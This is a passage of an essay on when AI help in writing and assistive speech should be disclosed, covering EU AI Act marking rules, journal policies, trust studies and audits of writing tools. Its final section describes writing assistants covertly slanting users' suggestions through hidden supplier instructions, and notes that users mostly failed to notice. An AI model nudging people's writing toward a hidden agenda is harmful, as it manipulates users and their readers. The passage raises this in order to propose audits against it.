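In 2026 the European Union amended the Act to give providers with generative systems on the market before 2 August more time, until 2 December, to add marks. The amendment did not delay the visible-label duty, which also covers text generated before August but published later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

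Independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical ways to comply with the marking and labelling duties, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that don't sign it must show that their own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied. The Commission has also proposed "AI-generated" icons, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). An icon could alert readers of a news site, but it can't show which claim a program changed, and the code doesn't extend the duties to private email.

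### Decoded sentences and copied voices

The European Commission's guidelines address speech devices more directly than predictive text suggestions. They exempt from marking any output that "only transforms authentic human input" through assistive technology for people with disabilities, because it doesn't alter the input's meaning. Their examples include augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) and customised synthetic voices.

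This describes Casey Harrell's decoder when it works. When it drops a "not", the output changes the meaning, but the decoder can't mark the change because it can't detect its own mistake. The exemption makes sense only if it depends on what the device is for. It doesn't protect listeners from decoding errors, which they have to catch by asking questions.

Bradford Smith's app probably falls outside the exemption when it composes a reply from what a visitor has said, since the reply doesn't start as Smith's own input. The provider, not Smith, would have any duty to mark it. The guidelines allow an exception for content that people consume immediately and nobody records, if marking isn't feasible and the people exposed to it know that AI generated it. Their examples are video games and virtual reality. The same reasoning could apply to spoken replies, but Smith's visitors would have to know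 that a model had written them.

Under the guidelines, realistic speech in a particular person's voice needs a mark, but customised voices that convey a disabled person's own words are exempt. The same voice software could therefore need a mark in one product and not in another.

Professional users must also label deep fakes, which include AI-generated audio that resembles a real person and would falsely seem authentic. One example in the guidelines is a video in which a synthetic copy of a chief executive congratulates the staff. The case of a lecturer with ALS who speaks through a copy of his old voice is different, because the audience is right to think he is addressing them. But the guidelines mention assistive devices only as an exception to marking, so it remains unclear whether he needs a label.

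UNESCO's nonbinding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025, covers speech implants but not ordinary predictive text, which doesn't record brain activity. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy, freedom of thought and informed consent. These principles support telling Harrell how a language model affects his sentences and who can see his brain data. They don't require him to tell listeners about the model, or provide a test of whether a decoded sentence is his.

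### Journal rules

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said since 2023 that researchers shouldn't list a chatbot as an author, because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics takes the same position. Both require an author to be able to answer for the paper, so a human author remains responsible for a sentence that a model wrote.

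The medical editors also ask authors to disclose AI-assisted technology and describe how they used it. Read literally, this covers a researcher who accepts one autocomplete suggestion in her conclusion. Nature's publisher doesn't require authors to declare AI help with grammar, spelling, style and similar copy editing of text they wrote themselves. She wouldn't have to mention a corrected comma under that policy, but a suggestion that added a new interpretation of her results would go beyond copy editing.

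Neither policy fits a researcher who writes a paper through a speech implant. A language model helped produce every sentence, so a literal reading would require a declaration even if the device transcribed her perfectly. It would be more useful for her to say that she dictated the paper through a decoder and checked the text. Preece and colleagues did something similar when they set the passages in Preece's voice in bold and explained how they had put them together. Readers learn far more from this than they would from a standard statement about software.

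### What people do when disclosure is up to them

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2024) report two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people wrote short personal texts with help from a language model. Participants tended not to feel that they owned or had authored the AI-generated text, but they generally didn't publicly name the AI as an author either. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

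Draxler and colleagues measured how much participants felt they owned a text, not whether they endorsed it on reflection. Signing a text also tells readers who will answer for it, so a signature could be accurate about responsibility but misleading about who chose the words. The gap between felt ownership and declared authorship is not specific to AI, since it was larger when participants believed their ghostwriter was human.

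People's views on disclosure also depend on whether they are writing or reading. The University of Chicago describes a 2026 study in which Jingchao Fang and Mina Lee surveyed 727 people and found that the odds of considering disclosure necessary were nearly 80% lower for writers than for readers. For example, if 60% of readers wanted disclosure in a particular case, their odds would be 1.5 to 1. Odds 80% lower would be 0.3 to 1, which means about 23% of writers would want it.

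The writer's effort made no significant difference to these judgments. People cared more about how directly the AI's text had entered the final version, how easily something else could have replaced its contribution, and whether the writer had directed the AI or let it lead. In another study, described by the University of Chicago, 20 freelance science journalists were generally open to using AI to find information and get feedback, but resisted using it for ideas and drafts. They seem to have been most protective of the stages where a writer decides what to say and how to say it.

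Writers also have a practical reason not to disclose AI use. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which professors, managers, analysts, investment funds and others were consistently trusted less if they disclosed using AI than if they didn't. The loss of trust remained when disclosure was compulsory, and it was smaller among people with favourable attitudes to technology. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

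Exposure reduces trust in a writer more than disclosure does, but this encourages honesty only if exposure is likely. If disclosure reduces trust by 10 points and exposure by 15, staying silent is the better bet unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase in an email runs almost no risk of exposure and may even gain from it, since readers in one of Röttger's studies entrusted slightly more money to the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs when they didn't know about the AI. A rule that relies on people to report themselves will therefore tend to penalise those who follow it.

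### Three possible triggers

A disclosure rule also has to specify what triggers it. The trigger could be any use of a tool, a tool supplying a certain share of the words, or a tool changing the claim. The table applies each trigger to a corrected typo, the argument about small shops, and a remark that Harrell's device decodes exactly as he meant it. For the share of words, the table uses a threshold of half.

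| Trigger | Corrected typo | Accepted argument | Harrell's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of a tool | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose whenever he speaks |
| Over half the words | No | Depends on the length of the text | Disclose, since the device produced every word |
| A change to the claim | No | Disclose if the tool added or strengthened it | No |

The simplest rule to state, disclosure after any use, would put a notice on nearly everything, because almost everyone uses a spelling checker. Readers would soon ignore the notice. The rule would also put a permanent label on Harrell's speech.

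Counting words is less precise than it looks because the result depends on how much text one counts. The program supplied seven of the nine words in "The closure will drive small shops out of business", or 78%. If the whole email has 300 words and the user typed the rest, the program's share falls to about 2%. Even a small share can matter a great deal. When a phone changed "not" to "now", a woman went to a closed pharmacy as a result. With a decoder, a word count attributes every word to the machine, even when the transcription is perfect.

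Requiring disclosure when software affects the claim comes closest to telling the councillor what he needs to know. He hardly needs to know that software corrected "buisness", but he might want to know that it changed "might" to "will". The editing exception in the AI Act uses a similar idea, although it also counts changes of style. Fang and Lee's results only partly support this trigger, because their respondents cared about both what the AI contributed and how directly its text appeared in the final version.

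This is difficult because someone has to know what the claim would have been without the suggestion, and few people keep a record of their views from before a suggestion appeared. It would be more realistic to ask the woman to disclose any substantial point she knows came from the tool, though that rule would miss the changes she didn't notice.

Disclosure is more useful when the writer wants to keep what the tool added than when the tool's change is a mistake. A note saying that the text about the pharmacy had been autocorrected would still have left the man's sister with the wrong opening hours.

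### Whether disabled speakers should have to disclose

People who listen to a device user have some reason to want disclosure. A listener who knows that Harrell uses a decoder can ask again when an answer is surprising, and is less likely to blame him for an odd word. Smith's visitors might reasonably want to know whether he composed a reply or picked it from a list, particularly if they take it as a sign of how he feels. When someone relies on an answer to make a serious decision, such as whether to operate, the chance of an error may be important.

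The case against a general duty is stronger. Explaining a device can mean revealing a medical condition to strangers. Disclosure could also make people dismiss what a user says, if the trust penalty that Schilke and Reimann found extends to disabled speakers, which they did not test. Weinberg's friend began to doubt his words even though the model supplied text in very few of his messages. Disclosure also takes time. A person who produces 8 words a minute would need a minute to say "I am using AI to help me speak." A button could play the notice faster, but everyone would soon tire of hearing it before every remark.

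A general duty to disclose would also be unfair if it applied only to speech devices. Many people without disabilities send suggested replies without disclosing it. If a colleague can accept "Thanks, that works for me" on her phone without a notice, Smith should be able to pick the same words from his screen without one.

The fairest rule would require disclosure under the same conditions for everyone. Harrell wouldn't need to disclose his device's role in a remark it had decoded as he meant it, just as someone who dictates to a phone doesn't. Smith would have the same reason as any other writer to disclose that a substantial argument came from a model. Where an error could cause serious harm, the surgeon or official relying on the user's answer should ask how the device works and help check the answer. This takes them much less effort than it takes the user, and they don't need a notice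 on everything else he says.

If a device might add claims that the user didn't come up with, its maker could also give him a quick way to say "The app suggested that". He could use it when he thinks the listener would want to know, or when he wants to share the blame for a remark.

### Auditing suppliers for slanted suggestions

Users can't disclose a slant they haven't noticed. The woman sees one suggestion and can't know what the program offers other people. An auditor could give the program thousands of unfinished sentences about road closures, some neutral and some leaning each way, and record how often its suggestions support or oppose a closure. If 600 of 1,000 suggestions opposed it, the margin of sampling error would be about 3 percentage points. The auditor should also record how strong the claims are, because a program could balance arguments for and against closures and still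 regularly change "might" to "will".

The main argument for audits is that the alternatives are weak. Most participants in the experiments with biased assistants didn't notice the bias, and the warnings didn't protect them. One supplier can also influence millions of texts through a hidden instruction. The supplier may be unaware of a slant that came from the training data, but an audit can detect that too.

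Critics can fairly ask what the auditor should count as unslanted. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote without an assistant argued more often that social media is bad than that it is good. An assistant that imitated them would lean against social media, while one that gave each side equal space would push them towards a more favourable view. On factual questions, equal space may be wrong, because an assistant shouldn't suggest that the earth is flat as often as it suggests that the earth is round. A government that decided the right balance would have considerable power over what people write.

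Some slants are also deliberate and defensible. A campaign group might openly offer its supporters an assistant that argues for its cause, and the hiring assistant that Liu and colleagues built favoured words about competence to counter a stereotype. Audits also have practical limits. A result can go out of date when the supplier changes its model, personalised suggestions may differ from those an auditor sees, and the small companies that make communication aids could struggle to afford audits.

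European law doesn't currently require an audit of this kind for ordinary writing assistants. The EU's 2026 amendments let suppliers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct some kinds of bias, but explicitly don't require them to look for it. For AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, the amendments refer to the risk assessments and audits already required by the EU's Digital Services Act. Those rules could cover a writing tool on a large social network, but they generally don't cover private email. The AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which would be hard to prove from one suggested phrase about shops.

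A narrower duty would avoid most of the dispute about balance. Rules could require suppliers to tell users about any instruction to favour one side of a public question. Large suppliers could also be required to let independent auditors check that statement and publish how their suggestions lean, without prescribing a correct lean. A campaign group could keep its assistant if it was open about the purpose, but a company that secretly set an email program to oppose road closures would break the rule. For speech decoders, the same audit should measure how often the device changes a refusal into agreement, since a slant towards "yes" could harm a patient more than any political slant.
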